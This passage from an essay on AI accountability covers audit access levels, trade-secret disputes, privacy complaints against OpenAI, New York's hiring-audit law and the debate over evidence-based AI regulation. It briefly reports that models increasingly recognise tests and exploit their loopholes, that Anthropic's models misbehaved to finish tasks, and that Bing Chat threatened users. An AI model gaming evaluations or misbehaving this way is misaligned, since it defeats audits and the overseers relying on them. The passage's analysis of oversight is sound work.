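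An auditor can look for those reasons in the design records, which show who set the requirements, what alternatives they rejected and how they tested the result. The auditor can also examine outcomes. Kroll gives the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess people who have been arrested. The news organisation ProPublica compared its scores with what happened afterwards and found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. Kroll calls deploying a system that nobody has adequately examined "malpractice". Kroll also treats a failure to make a system's results reproducible as a design choice, and the later work at Thinking Machines largely supports this view.

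Kroll is wary of demanding explanations because a system can attach a plausible explanation to a wrong answer, and people tend to trust what a machine tells them. Language models have since strengthened this concern, because their written reasoning can be unreliable.

Other parts of Kroll's argument fit today's models less well. Kroll was writing about systems with a fixed task, such as scoring borrowers or choosing advertisements. The developer of a general-purpose model never decided that it was fit to advise a pharmacy's customers, and may not know that the pharmacy uses it. Kroll's claim that designers consider the behaviour of any artefact while they build it is also too strong for models whose abilities emerge from training.

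The argument still holds for the pharmacy, which chose one model for one narrow task. It can say which questions it tried, or admit that it tried none. The developer made a vaguer judgment, that the model was safe enough to release to the public, but it should still have test results and a record of who approved the release. Its excuse also weakens with time, because once it knows that people use its model for something, continuing to sell the model is a decision about that use. OpenAI was able to count conversations about suicide, and a developer could count conversations about medicines the same way.

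A company that says it can't explain its model still has to explain why it thought the model was ready. Its reasons may have been bad or never written down, and they won't tell an auditor why the model gave a particular answer.

### What an auditor can learn with each kind of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access, and an auditor may have more than one.

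| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's answers to the auditor's questions | That a failure happens, and how often on those questions | Causes, and failures that no question triggered |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as the probabilities of possible next words | How close the model came to a different answer | Most of what happens inside the model |
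| White-box | All the parameters and internal activity, and the ability to retrain the model | Hidden abilities, some causes, and failures that are hard to find by asking | What the developer tested, knew and decided |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | What the developer looked for, what it found and what it did next | Whether the system behaves as the documents describe |

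Black-box access is useful. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls it the minimum for an informative audit because it provides concrete evidence about the system itself. The paper also says the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, which is too optimistic for models that can recognise a test. An auditor who can only ask questions also can't tell which part of a product produced a response. If the pharmacy's chatbot refuses to discuss overdoses, the model may have learned to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked a dangerous answer. If it was the filter, the pharmacy could let dangerous answers through by changing it later.

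White-box access allows another kind of evidence. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may adapt its answers to a user's politics. An auditor with black-box access can try many conversations and report that none showed bias. With white-box access, the auditor can train a small program to predict, from the model's internal activity alone, whether the user claimed to be liberal or conservative. If no such program can do better than chance, the model probably isn't using that information. The test is imperfect because a better program might succeed where the first failed, and because a model may represent a user's politics without this affecting its answer.

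Even complete access to the parameters won't show whether the developer ever tested the model's advice about medicines. The auditor needs the test records for that. Documents are often more useful than the model for checking a claim that something can't be known, because they can show whether the developer investigated and found nothing or never investigated.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of assurance for audits of the most capable models. At the lowest, a small team spends a few weeks or months querying the system and largely takes the company's word for the rest. The paper's very rough estimate of the cost is $300,000 to $600,000. At the second level, which might cost $1 million or more, auditors interview staff and rerun some of the company's own tests, so they can detect carelessness and cherry-picked results. Auditors could expect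 to catch most concealment only at the third level, where they have white-box access to every model and continuing access to internal messages about safety. The fourth level is for companies that may be trying to cheat.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the lowest level of audit matched the best current practice and that the top two levels were not yet feasible. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have an interest in demand for audits, but they openly say what cheaper audits miss. If a company tells an auditor at the lowest level that a behaviour can't be explained, the auditor has no basis for disagreeing, though even unlimited access would leave some behaviour unexplained. Casper and colleagues conclude that readers can't properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had.

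### Scores that only the vendor could check

In Houston, an explanation existed, but the vendor kept it secret. From 2011 the city's school district rated teachers partly with software from a private company, SAS. The software estimated how much a teacher's pupils had improved on standardised tests compared with the state average, then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. Teachers who scored below −2 got the worst rating, so a meaningless difference, such as that between −1.99 and −2.01, could lower a teacher's rating. The district aimed to keep employing no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

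Seven teachers and their union sued in 2014. SAS treated its code as a trade secret and withheld it even from the district. The district admitted that it neither checked the scores nor paid anyone else to check them, and that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert couldn't either, despite having much more access to the code than a teacher would get. Correcting one teacher's data could change every other teacher's score, and the district told teachers that rerunning the analysis would be very costly.

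In the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017), Judge Stephen Smith refused to dismiss the claim that this violated the teachers' right to due process, a fair procedure before the government takes away their jobs. He relied on an earlier case about air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have the samples retested. He did not think SAS had to reveal its code, and wrote that the proper remedy was to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact".

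The teachers lost their other claims, including one that the scores had no rational connection with good teaching. The case then settled. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a statement from the local union's national parent, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test or challenge. It also paid $237,000 in legal costs.

Houston fits poorly with Kroll's claim that whoever deploys a system has reasons for believing it adequate, because the school district trusted its scores without checking that SAS had calculated them correctly. But an auditor who asked the district for its reasons would soon have discovered that it had not checked.

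Private companies don't owe their customers constitutional due process, but European data protection law gives people a similar claim. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When the customer asked how the agency had reached its result, the agency invoked trade secrecy. In February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), the EU Court of Justice ruled that people in this position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complicated formula is not enough. The law professor Ignacio Cofone, in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, calls the obstacle such a formula creates a literacy gap, because experts could understand the system but the people it affects could not.

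The judges suggested that a company might explain how much the result would have changed with different personal data. The agency can work this out by changing one input at a time and recording the new score. If it reports that the customer would have passed with two more years at the same address, the customer can check whether the agency had the right address. Casper and colleagues warn that such comparisons can fail to identify the real causes of a decision, so a regulator may want deeper access to verify them. Still, a company can hardly argue that its model is too complex for it to attempt these comparisons.

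The court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The ruling covers automated decisions with serious effects, such as a refusal of credit, so it doesn't entitle people to an explanation of every chatbot answer.

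### False facts that OpenAI said it could not correct

A chatbot developer's claim that something is impossible can be partly true. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to the country's data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. EU law requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It said it could block answers to prompts that contained the person's name, but this would also block all other information about them.

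Nobody can look up a date of birth in a model's parameters and overwrite it, as they could in a database. But noyb had also asked what data OpenAI held about the person and where it came from, and a company can keep records of its training data however complex its model is. OpenAI later gave Canadian regulators a more specific reason, which was that its training data is unstructured, so it is hard to tell which person with a common name a passage describes.

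noyb's second complaint concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. The answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025). By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT had begun searching the web when users asked about a person, and it no longer repeated the story. OpenAI said this made such errors "less likely", as Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children* reports. It had reduced the problem by changing the product around the model, without having to find the false story in the parameters. noyb objects that the false information may still be in there.

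The complainants also withheld evidence. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* notes that noyb released one screenshot, not the full conversation, so outsiders can't tell whether Holmen's earlier messages influenced what ChatGPT said. The Decoder could not reproduce the answer with ChatGPT or four other chatbots.

Neither complaint has led to a decision. The Austrian regulator tried to broker a settlement in the first case, which then moved to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main European establishment, as noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records. The Irish regulator now leads on the second complaint too. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* lists both as pending, the first two years and five months after filing and the second after one year and eight months. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 for several violations of data protection law,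 but a court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) summarises an inquiry by four Canadian privacy offices into GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the inquiry began. OpenAI had tested the models' accuracy on subjects such as mathematics and history, but had not assessed whether they generally gave accurate personal information when users asked about someone. The regulators accepted that the technology made access to personal data difficult, but still found that OpenAI had not given people adequate ways to see, correct and delete their data.

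OpenAI could have measured how often ChatGPT's answers about people were wrong, even if it couldn't correct them all. The investigators relied on written submissions and interviews with OpenAI's staff as well as their own tests. Tests alone could not have shown them that OpenAI had never measured this.

### Employers that decided the law did not cover them

Under New York City's Local Law 144, auditors can check hiring tools for bias without anyone explaining how they work. The law, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to have an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor mainly compares how the tool treats different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, for example, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.75. A neural network is no harder to audit this way than a simple points system.

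But the law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and the city's rules define this narrowly. For instance, a tool is covered if its score outweighs every other criterion, but not if the score is one of several equally weighted criteria. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and they don't have to tell anyone if they decide it doesn't.

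*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted the notices that the law requires for candidates. The others might have been breaking the law, using tools it didn't cover or using no such tools, and outsiders could not tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance". The missing documents show that the law produced little information, but not that the employers' tools were biased.

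The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work well, because candidates seldom know that software has rejected them.

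### Which reasons for secrecy can confidential inspection meet?

Trade secrets are the easiest to protect during an audit. Financial auditors and prospective buyers of companies already read confidential files under nondisclosure agreements, sometimes in isolated "clean rooms". An AI developer can let auditors run tests on a model's internals without letting them copy its parameters. It can also give them a mock model to develop tests on, then run those tests on the real one. Casper and colleagues point out that developers regularly try to hire one another's researchers, who may pose a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors do.

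Confidential inspection doesn't help everyone, though. Even if an auditor approved the software, a Houston teacher still couldn't show that somebody had entered her pupils' results wrongly unless she or her expert could see the calculation behind her score.

Security is a stronger objection, because a thief who copies the parameters has the whole model and the developer can't take it back. Special hardware may eventually let auditors test a model without being able to copy it, and without the developer seeing their questions. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and AISI have tried such a system, but only with small models not in commercial use. For larger models, auditors may have to work at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites.

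Confidential inspection only partly addresses privacy objections, because chat logs and training data contain information about people who never agreed to an audit, and an auditor who promises confidentiality still reads it. Developers can often give auditors totals instead of the records themselves, or have software search the records and report the results. If a dispute is about one person's conversation, as in Holmen's case, that person can agree to release it.

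Some developers also argue that people would game a system if they knew how it worked. Cofone replies that this is a danger only if people can change the factor easily and don't actually improve their standing by changing it. Someone who pays their bills on time for years to get a better credit score has become a better borrower. The argument is much stronger for a chatbot's safeguards, because an attacker can reword a request with almost no effort. Developers can reasonably show auditors the details of those safeguards without publishing them. Auditors need some secrecy too, since a developer that knew the test questions in advance could train its model to pass.

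These objections seldom justify withholding overall error rates. Cofone's main example is nH Predict, a tool that a UnitedHealth subsidiary used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after an illness or injury. According to a lawsuit, patients who appealed against a refusal of coverage won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one in 500 appealed. This may be evidence of widespread errors, as Cofone believes, but patients with strong cases are probably the most likely to appeal. Out of 100,000 refusals, fewer than 200 would have gone to appeal, and those appeals would be weak evidence about the other 99,800. Independent doctors could review a random sample of the refusals that weren't appealed, without seeing any code.

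In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce its policies, training materials, employee performance records and information about its internal AI review board, but did not ask the company to publish its source code.

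## Is uncertainty a reason to delay AI regulation or to pass it?

Courts and auditors usually judge one company or system at a time, while legislators write rules for a whole industry, often before the harm they fear has happened. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), legislators therefore face an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, their rules may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden jump in what AI can do may leave society unprepared or make the damage impossible to prevent.

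Governments that act early also risk entrenching measures that don't work, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Once companies have hired staff and built systems to comply with a bad rule, some may have an interest in keeping it.

### The case for waiting

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models. He wanted risk management "rooted in science and fact". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had objected to the bill because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties or create weapons. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of older technology such as search engines. Casper, Krueger and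 Hadfield-Menell (2025) collect and criticise these statements in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*.

Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) that only "highly committal policy" should have to meet a "high evidentiary standard". They also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring. One of the 17, Alondra Nelson, accuses AI companies of profiting from uncertainty, a view that is consistent with wanting good evidence before a government restricts them.

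Perhaps the strongest argument for waiting comes from another of the 17, Arvind Narayanan, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor. Their paper, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), examines estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of a crash from the records of similar drivers, but there is no such record for extinctions caused by AI. Scientists have never observed a civilisation-ending asteroid either, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate, whereas nobody has a comparable theory for AI.

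That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament whose participants spent months trying to persuade one another, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%.

A forecaster's track record doesn't settle who is right, because it shows very little about their skill at judging tiny probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who is identical except for never giving a figure below 1%. Their forecasts differ on only about one event in a hundred, and overestimating those events barely hurts the second forecaster's score. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

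Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on such risk estimates. They think a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a guess is not good enough. They recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

One reader objected that uncertainty can support either side. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely, which is a confident claim about an unprecedented event. A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that explicit probabilities let people track who is consistently accurate. This works for short-term forecasts, such as when a model will pass a certain test, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept, but it doesn't work for forecasts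 of extinction.

Their argument also gives companies less of an excuse than it might seem to, because it applies only to events that have never happened. The pharmacy can't use it to justify not measuring how often its chatbot gives bad advice.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give their position as of November 2026. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. This position builds on *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compared AI with electricity and the internet. They want to improve society's ability to withstand AI's failures, which they consider the most neglected defence. They also plan to collect evidence themselves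 by regularly testing whether AI can carry out open-ended AI research on its own, so that they have early warning if it can. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had produced.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues reply that waiting for evidence can keep it from appearing. Companies hold much of the evidence and decide what to release. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft worked on fixing the product but never published a report on what went wrong. Researchers also learn more about harms that are easy to measure. For example, they can easily detect a model's openly prejudiced statements but may miss subtler bias in the words it associates with different groups.

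A clean record can also reassure people more than it should. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. By the formula used for the pharmacy's clean tests, nine successes rule out only failure rates above about 28%, at 95% confidence.

Casper and colleagues point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who later broke with the company, describing a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, because the judges in the Bendectin litigation were right to demand sound scientific evidence.

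Their own proposal depends on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their AI systems, just as a ban on an ingredient limits what manufacturers can put in food. Process regulation limits how developers work, and the food equivalent is a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet. A law forbidding chatbots to discuss medicines would be substantive, while one requiring the pharmacy to test its chatbot on dangerous drug combinations and report the error rate would be process regulation.

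Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive regulation. They think it is a reason to pass process regulation, because such rules produce the missing information. They list 15 goals for regulators, including a register of advanced models, risk assessments by developers and outsiders, reports of serious incidents, and protection for whistleblowers.

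A simple calculation, with invented figures, supports them. Suppose a new kind of chatbot has a probability *p* of being dangerous, and will do $100 million of harm if it is. Banning it would prevent the harm but cost $10 million in lost benefits. An investigation would cost $1 million and settle the question in time, so the government would impose the ban only if the chatbot was dangerous. The expected cost in millions of dollars is 100*p* for waiting, 10 for an immediate ban and 1 + 10*p* for investigating first.

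| Probability of danger | Wait | Ban now | Investigate first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $0.5 million | $10 million | $1.05 million |
| 5% | $5 million | $10 million | $1.5 million |
| 50% | $50 million | $10 million | $6 million |
| 95% | $95 million | $10 million | $10.5 million |

Without an investigation, the ban is worthwhile only if *p* is above 10%, so someone who thinks *p* is 2% and someone who thinks it is 60% will disagree about the ban. But investigating first is the best option for any *p* between about 1% and 90%, so both can support it without agreeing on *p*. This kind of policy fits Narayanan and Kapoor's advice and doesn't rely on the precise probabilities they distrust.

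The result assumes that the investigation is cheap and conclusive. If it had only an even chance of settling the question, it would be the best option between about 2% and 80%. If it could reveal nothing, the government would waste $1 million on it.

### Are process rules as cheap as their supporters say?

Casper and colleagues argue that the burden would be light, partly because the leading developers have already promised to do some of the most demanding things on the list. Their claim is hard to dispute for a register of models, but not for an independent risk assessment. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the most basic audit costs several hundred thousand dollars, which could ruin a start-up, though it is trivial for a company that spends a billion dollars on a model.

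Governments can exempt small developers by applying the rules only to models that took more than a set amount of money or computing power to build. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds, though they acknowledge that cost and computing power can be poor guides to danger. For example, a model that was cheap to build could give a pharmacy's customers harmful advice.

Some process rules also restrict more than their name suggests. A rule that requires a developer to complete a risk assessment before releasing a model delays the release. If a regulator can reject the assessment, the rule works much like a licensing requirement.

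Developers may also fear that disclosure will lead to lawsuits or stricter laws. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded people to act, and that a democratic society shouldn't need protection from information. That is a good reason for legislators to ignore the objection, but it also implies that disclosure can cost a company far more than the expense of the paperwork.

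The opposite problem is a rule that is inexpensive to follow but reveals little, such as New York City's law on hiring software, under which few employers have published audits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so badly chosen tests could mislead regulators. Governments can also entrench a bad process rule as easily as a bad ban. If a law required one particular test, for example, developers might keep passing it long after it had stopped measuring anything useful.

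### What industry ties can show

Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 researchers behind the 2024 statement had links to AI businesses that it did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta and others had co-founded AI companies. In October 2024 the group added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not say what these were.

The complaint about disclosure is fair, because policymakers needed to know who might gain from the advice. But the affiliations don't establish why the researchers gave it. The other 12 signed the same text, and some of the five went on to do things that are hard to reconcile with a plan to delay all regulation. In the month of the veto, Newsom asked three experts to lead a study of AI policy. Fei-Fei Li, one of the five, was among them, and Percy Liang, also one of the five, became a senior adviser. Bommasani was a lead writer.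 Their report, published in June 2025, supported public disclosure, outside assessments, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harm, all of which resemble items on Casper and colleagues' list.

This shows that someone can ask for evidence first and later support rules that would produce it. Even so, it doesn't prove that the five were disinterested, since a company that expects regulation may prefer disclosure to tighter restrictions.

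Casper and colleagues also set quotations from AI policy debates beside quotations from opponents of tobacco and climate regulation and ask readers to guess which is which. The quotations do sound alike, but someone honestly asking for better evidence would use much the same words.

### What the California report learned from history

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), Bommasani and colleagues count simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, not only harm that has already happened. Nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive damage. They use several historical comparisons themselves.

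The first is the internet, whose designers built it for a small community of users who trusted one another. Researchers were already calling for better computer security in 1976. In 1988 the graduate student Robert Tappan Morris released a program meant to count the machines on the internet, and it compromised 5 to 10% of them within a day. Policymakers dealt with the incident but not the underlying weaknesses, which became much harder to fix once businesses and the public depended on the network. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the opportunity to build in safety may not last. This is a serious problem with waiting to regulate, because technologies can become entrenched just as laws can.

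They conclude from the cases of tobacco and fossil fuels that companies should disclose what they know about risks and that outsiders should verify it, an approach they call "trust but verify". They are careful not to suggest that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies. They also describe three successes: pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the US government required belts in new cars from 1968. Seat belts made driving safer without making cars less useful.

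All of these cases favour regulation. None involves a rule that turned out to be premature, so they illustrate only one side of the evidence dilemma and can't show whether regulating too early or too late is the more common mistake. Silicone breast implants would have been a useful addition. The FDA restricted them before research largely cleared them of causing systemic disease, though the restriction was not purely an overreaction, because the implants often ruptured.

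Bommasani and colleagues also describe how much the evidence changed in the nine months after the SB 1047 veto. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and OpenAI expected that its models would soon be able to help novices create known biological threats. Supporters of the veto could cite this better evidence to argue that waiting had worked, although the abilities had emerged by then too, and much of the evidence came from tests that developers had chosen to run and publish. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for lack of evidence, but the veto also gave up a source of evidence, because the bill aimed partly to make developers' safety practices public.

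### Who brings evidence to regulators?

Before US federal agencies adopt a rule, they generally have to invite and consider public comments. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, used these comments to find out who supplies evidence about AI. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information, and kept 2,664 after removing very short comments, duplicates and supplementary attachments. They used a language model to extract the citations and tested its accuracy against comments they had labelled by hand. Then they compared different kinds of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

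Tran and colleagues estimate that a business comment of typical length contained about four citations, while comments of the same length contained nearly seven from trade associations and more than nine from universities and civil society groups. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues write that this "conflicts deeply" with businesses' own calls for evidence-based policymaking, and that those calls may be a delaying tactic.

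The numbers are awkward for any business that demands proof from others, but they don't prove that it wants to delay regulation. Tran and colleagues did not check whether the businesses that cited little were the same ones that called for evidence-based policy. A company describing its own product may have nothing to cite, and the count excluded any report it attached. Some businesses may also leave citations to their trade associations.

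A long list of citations can also be one-sided. Like the propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' model, a campaign group could cite 50 genuine studies that all favour its position. Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", meaning experts who widen the range of options before policymakers. But a count of citations can't show that the groups do this, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine how commenters used their sources.

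They also found little sign that businesses were swamping regulators with technical material or their own research. Businesses were not reliably more likely than others to cite themselves. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the study, 38 accounted for 55% of all self-citations, and these 38 included universities and civil society groups as well as companies. However, 64% of businesses' citations to their own research were to preprints, papers that had not yet been peer reviewed.

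### "We cannot rule it out"

AI companies sometimes treat uncertainty as a reason for caution. Bommasani and colleagues report that Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Under the definition Anthropic published that February, a model needed these safeguards if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers took similar precautions in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons.

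Anthropic was not saying that Opus 4 was dangerous. Suppose a developer's tests suggest that a model raises a novice's chance of making a weapon by between one and nine percentage points, and the developer considers anything above five unacceptable. These results neither prove nor rule out an unacceptable risk. A developer that acts only on proof of danger would release the model as is, while one that wants the danger ruled out would add safeguards. Both have the same evidence, so the outcome depends on where they place the burden of proof.

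Requiring proof of safety is easier to justify when the precaution does little harm. Anthropic could still release its model with a filter, and a filter that sometimes refuses a legitimate biologist does much less harm than having no model at all. The same standard would be unreasonable for a ban, because a government can't prove that any model is harmless and would have to ban them all.

### Can a warning be strategic too?

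Companies may benefit from exaggerating a danger as well as from exaggerating doubts about it. A model that might help someone build a weapon sounds powerful, which could impress investors. Large developers can afford expensive safety rules more easily than their smaller rivals can. Talk of future catastrophe can also distract from the mistakes chatbots make today. Tran and colleagues cite Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge's argument that technical claims about AI safety can steer governments towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies.

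People can also exaggerate a warning without being dishonest. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting, so surveys of either group may overstate the risk. They also think that giving a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment to AI safety. Some of this would apply in reverse to people who build careers on scepticism about AI, though Narayanan and Kapoor find the reasons for underestimating the risk less persuasive.

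But warnings can also hurt the company that gives them. Legislators may cite them to support stricter laws, and an injured customer's lawyer can use them to argue that the harm was foreseeable. Many people who give similar warnings have no AI product to sell. Even a self-serving warning may be correct. Merrell had a financial interest in defending Bendectin and was largely right about it.

A general statement that AI could be catastrophic commits a company to very little. Anthropic's statement about Opus 4, by contrast, concerned one model and one kind of danger, and the company added safeguards because of it. An outsider with access to the test results could check whether they were really inconclusive.

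## Which signals separate honest from strategic uncertainty?

When a company says something can't be known, outsiders usually have to judge that claim without seeing all of the company's files. They can look for signals, meaning facts that are more common when uncertainty is strategic than when it is honest. Eight signals are worth checking, but each has a possible innocent explanation, and a company that knows what outsiders look for can avoid showing some of them.

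### How much can one signal tell?

Suppose a regulator initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the pharmacy's "we could not have known" is strategic. She then finds a signal that appears in 80% of strategic cases and 20% of honest ones. Out of 1,000 such claims, 300 would be strategic, and 240 of those would show the signal. Of the 700 honest claims, 140 would also show it. So 240 of the 380 claims with the signal, or 63%, would be strategic.

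Bayes' rule gives the same answer with odds. The regulator starts with odds of 30 to 70 and multiplies them by how much more common the signal is in strategic cases:

(30/70) × (80/20) = 120/70

Odds of 120 to 70 are a probability of 63%. Only the ratio of a signal's frequency in strategic cases to its frequency in honest ones matters, so a signal can appear in almost every strategic case and still be nearly useless. If 95% of strategic cases and 90% of honest ones showed it, finding it would raise the regulator's estimate of the probability that the uncertainty is strategic from 30% to just 31%. Hiring experts may be a signal of this kind.

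All these percentages are illustrative. None of the studies of tobacco, oil and PFAS companies measured the real ones. That would require counting signals among honest companies too, and Goldberg and Vandenberg's list of tactics covered no honest companies. For now, we can use the calculation to find bad reasoning about a dispute, but not to determine whether the uncertainty is honest or strategic.

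### Private records contradict public statements

Dated internal documents were the most persuasive evidence in the tobacco, Exxon and DuPont cases, but outsiders often had to wait decades for a leak or a lawsuit to reveal them. If the pharmacy's manager wrote in March that the chatbot kept giving dangerous advice, then told reporters in June that nobody could have known, the March document would be almost enough on its own to show that the claimed uncertainty was strategic.

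Outside reviewers can sometimes compare private and public accounts much sooner. In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of the dangers from its own models, and gave a private version and extensive unpublished data to METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that in July the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This is a disagreement about judgement. It would have been much more serious if an internal Anthropic memo had reached METR's conclusion before the company published its own.

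Contradictions between documents can also be innocent. Anthropic (2026) published a system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 that rated alignment risk "low" in the summary and "very low" in a later section. On 25 June it changed the summary to "very low". In August it raised its estimate of misalignment risk to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In order, these ratings look like an editing mistake followed by a change of mind after the incidents. A lawyer who left out the dates could make it look as if Anthropic had told its staff one thing and the public another.

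Another Anthropic assessment rated the risk "very low" even though the company had seen its models misbehave to finish difficult tasks. Critics may find that rating too generous, but Anthropic published the observation beside it, whereas DuPont kept its reason for concern from its workers.

A company can hardly change a dated message once many people have copies. But it can tell staff to discuss awkward subjects by phone. A damning memo is therefore stronger evidence of strategic uncertainty than the absence of incriminating records is of honest uncertainty.

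### Doubt covers harms but not benefits

An outsider can check for this signal by comparing a company's advertising with its account of the dangers. In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei, the company's president, writes that cyberdefenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws, and that the World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. By contrast, the company gives its overall verdict on misalignment in one word, "low".

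Most of that difference is innocent, because Anthropic can count flaws people have found, but nobody can count catastrophes that haven't happened. The comparison is fairer when the benefit and the harm require the same measurement. If the pharmacy advertises that its chatbot answers 95% of questions correctly, somebody must have graded a sample of answers, so the pharmacy can't say that its rate of dangerous answers is unmeasurable. Similarly, Houston's school district trusted software enough to put teachers' jobs at risk, but told them that rerunning the analysis to correct a mistake would be very costly.

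AI developers sometimes express doubt about more than the harms of their models. Salvaggio quotes Dario Amodei's answer when an interviewer asked why models become more capable with more data and computing power: "we still don't know". Salvaggio considers this myth-making, but Amodei was also admitting ignorance about what investors are paying for. Anthropic also said in its Risk Report that it had become less confident in one assessment because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models.

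A company can fake evenly spread doubt by adding a few cautious phrases to its brochures, so this balance is weak evidence that its uncertainty is honest.

### Investors, customers and courts hear different accounts

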